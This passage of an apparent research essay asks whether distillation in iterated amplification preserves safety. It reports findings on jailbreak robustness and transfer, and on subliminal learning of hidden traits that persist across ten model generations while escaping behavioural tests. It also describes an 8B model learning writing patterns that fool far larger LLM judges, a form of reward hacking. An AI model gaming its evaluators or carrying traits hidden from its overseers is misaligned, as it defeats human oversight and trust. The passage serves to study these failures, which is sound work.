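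*EOPSA* (2026) reports that by step 200 of training, a student model defended itself better than its initial teacher did. The teacher was the same model with extra information in its prompt, which makes this a small case of amplification followed by distillation. The researchers attribute the result to training on only the parts of the teacher's answers that mattered for safety. Distillation can therefore preserve safety, at least on the tests the developers chose.

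### Does a student keep its teacher's robustness?

Researchers first studied whether distillation preserves robustness in image classifiers, where an attacker changes the pixels slightly to produce a wrong label. In a 2020 paper, Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that a student trained only on ordinary images can inherit much of a robust teacher's resistance to these attacks. They got better results with adversarially robust distillation. For each training image, this method searches for a small change that fools the current student, then trains the student to give the changed image the label that the teacher gives the original. The search continues throughout training, so the student is trained against attacks on its own weaknesses, not only its teacher's.

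AlphaGo Zero's distillation step has no such search. The network learns from positions that arise when it plays itself, which corresponds to training on ordinary images. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) adapts the method to language models. Its attack rewords a harmful request until the model's safeguards fail, and the teaching signal comes from the model itself.

How well a language model preserves its teacher's safety depends heavily on whose text it learns from. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student imitates it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each next word. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared the two methods using a teacher that had learned safe behaviour from the start of its training. The on-policy student came closest to the teacher's resistance to attack. The off-policy student could end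 up less robust than a model that had received only ordinary safety training.

One plausible reason is that an off-policy student never trains on its own mistakes. If it writes a few words that its teacher would not have written, it is in a situation that the training data doesn't cover. Grading the student's own text covers the situations it usually gets into, but this would not have helped KataGo with rings, which are too rare in its own games.

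Distillation can also reduce safety even when its whole purpose is to improve it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found this with distillation meant to prevent multilingual jailbreaks, although it cites earlier work in which robustness did pass from teacher to student. Distillation can transfer weaknesses too. In three pairs of models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that distillation made a jailbreak written for one model in the pair more likely to work on the other.

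### Can a student pick up traits that the data doesn't show?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for some animal and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the lists. The student came to prefer the same animal. Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way, which would be a serious problem for an overseer who relies on reading the training data.

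In the original experiments, this worked only if teacher and student started from the same model or from closely matched ones. A short calculation for a simplified case explains why. Let both start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training change its weights by a small amount Δ. Write J for the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

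$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative for any inputs, so a student that imitates the teacher on lists of numbers moves partly in the direction that made the teacher like owls or, at worst, at a right angle to it. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The guarantee covers one small step, but transfer may still occur without it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tried many pairs of small models and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise among those students.

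| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is far stronger with one. Tang and colleagues also found it in on-policy distillation, in which the student generates all the text.

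Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found it only when training adjusted a small set of added weights, whereas Tang and colleagues also found it when training adjusted the whole network. Africa and Mani left it out of their study because they could not produce it reliably across models. Cleaning the data more thoroughly may not stop it, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits survived a faithful paraphrase of the training text.

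#### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the step ten times. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write number lists. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, had that copy write lists for the next one, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher named an owl every time. The first student did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never named one in 300 attempts.

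The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activations had moved in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. By the tenth generation, this measure was still about 57% of the teacher's level. When they removed the standard instructions at the start of the conversation, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal measure stayed positive on every prompt. A test of behaviour alone would therefore have missed the trait these models still carried. Adding a student's internal shift to the original model made it name owls in 18.9% of answers, even without those instructions.

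These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because an unusually large share of their number lists survived the filter. The trait might disappear altogether by an eleventh or hundredth generation. Still, the result casts some doubt on the induction argument's premise about distillation. IDA's models would probably descend from one another or share a starting model, and hidden traits pass on most easily between models related in this way. The owl preference did fade from round to round, as most traits did in the experiments by Roe and colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring.

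### Models that learned to fool a judge

FAR.AI predicted that a model trained to win a judge's approval would find the judge's blind spots. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) observed this for tasks whose answers no program can check. Training with judges that reason before scoring produced better models than training with judges that don't, according to a separate, stronger evaluator. But with enough training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned writing patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size.

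The judges were fooled despite being much larger, which adds to the doubts about Christiano's hope that a stronger overseer would be hard to fool. The experiment is an imperfect test of his proposal, since his overseer could also question the model and examine its reasoning.

A model can also go wrong while its judgement of its own answers improves. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model answered each problem several times and earned a reward for agreeing with the majority. Between two updates, the majority's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the votes became more unanimous. Developers could not have seen from this training signal that the model was also collapsing into endless repetition. The share of its test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

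### A fresh adversary after every round

The Go work suggests a more demanding test. After each round of training, researchers would freeze the new model, train an adversary against it from scratch, and record the least computation that produces a reliable attack. Call this cost Cₙ for round n. If the rounds preserve security, Cₙ should not fall. If they amplify it as Christiano hoped, Cₙ should grow by a constant factor each time:

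$$C_n = C_0\,r^n \quad \text{with } r > 1$$

The compute used to train the model matters too. If an attack takes 1,000 GPU-days in every round while the model's total training grows from 10,000 GPU-days to 40,000, security has held in absolute terms, but as a share of training compute, the attack has fallen from 10% to 2.5%.

The round-by-round studies by Shao, Roe, Vo and Xu and their respective colleagues did not measure how much effort an attack took after each round. Tseng and colleagues came close, recording the effort needed for each new attack on KataGo over nine rounds of attack and defence. But each adversary continued from the one before, and the victims were being trained to resist attacks, so the results don't show how ordinary self-play affects security. Redwood made the same kind of measurement on a language model, where an attack took 13 minutes before adversarial training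 and 26 minutes after.

Other projects include an attacker in the training loop. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model learns to attack and defend at the same time. This saves computation, but the two roles share weights, and the defender's tendency to refuse carried over to the attacker. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attacker refused to write 25.3% of the attacks. A falling attack success rate could therefore mean that the defender had improved or that the attacker was refusing more often. A separate adversary would avoid this ambiguity.

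*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a seven-round loop in which one model attacked Claude Haiku 4.5 and proposed changes to its instructions. After each round, an automatic gate rejected any change that made Haiku less safe on a set of test prompts. The gate accepted two changes and rejected five, including two that would have raised the rate of unsafe behaviour from about 1% to 2.2% and 3.3%. The test set had only about 90 prompts, so the final improvement from 1.1% to zero came from a single answer. The loop changed only Haiku's instructions, not its weights, so it involved no distillation.

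The full test would need several adversaries per round, because this kind of training depends so much on luck. It would also need a control model that stays the same between rounds and is attacked again each time, to show how much the measured difficulty of attack varies when the model doesn't change. Finally, it would need a way to check for failures that the adversary couldn't fool. The algorithmic tasks from 2018 would meet this last requirement with little compute, since the models are small and a program can check every answer. An adversary could learn to choose the permutations or graphs on which the distilled model goes wrong.
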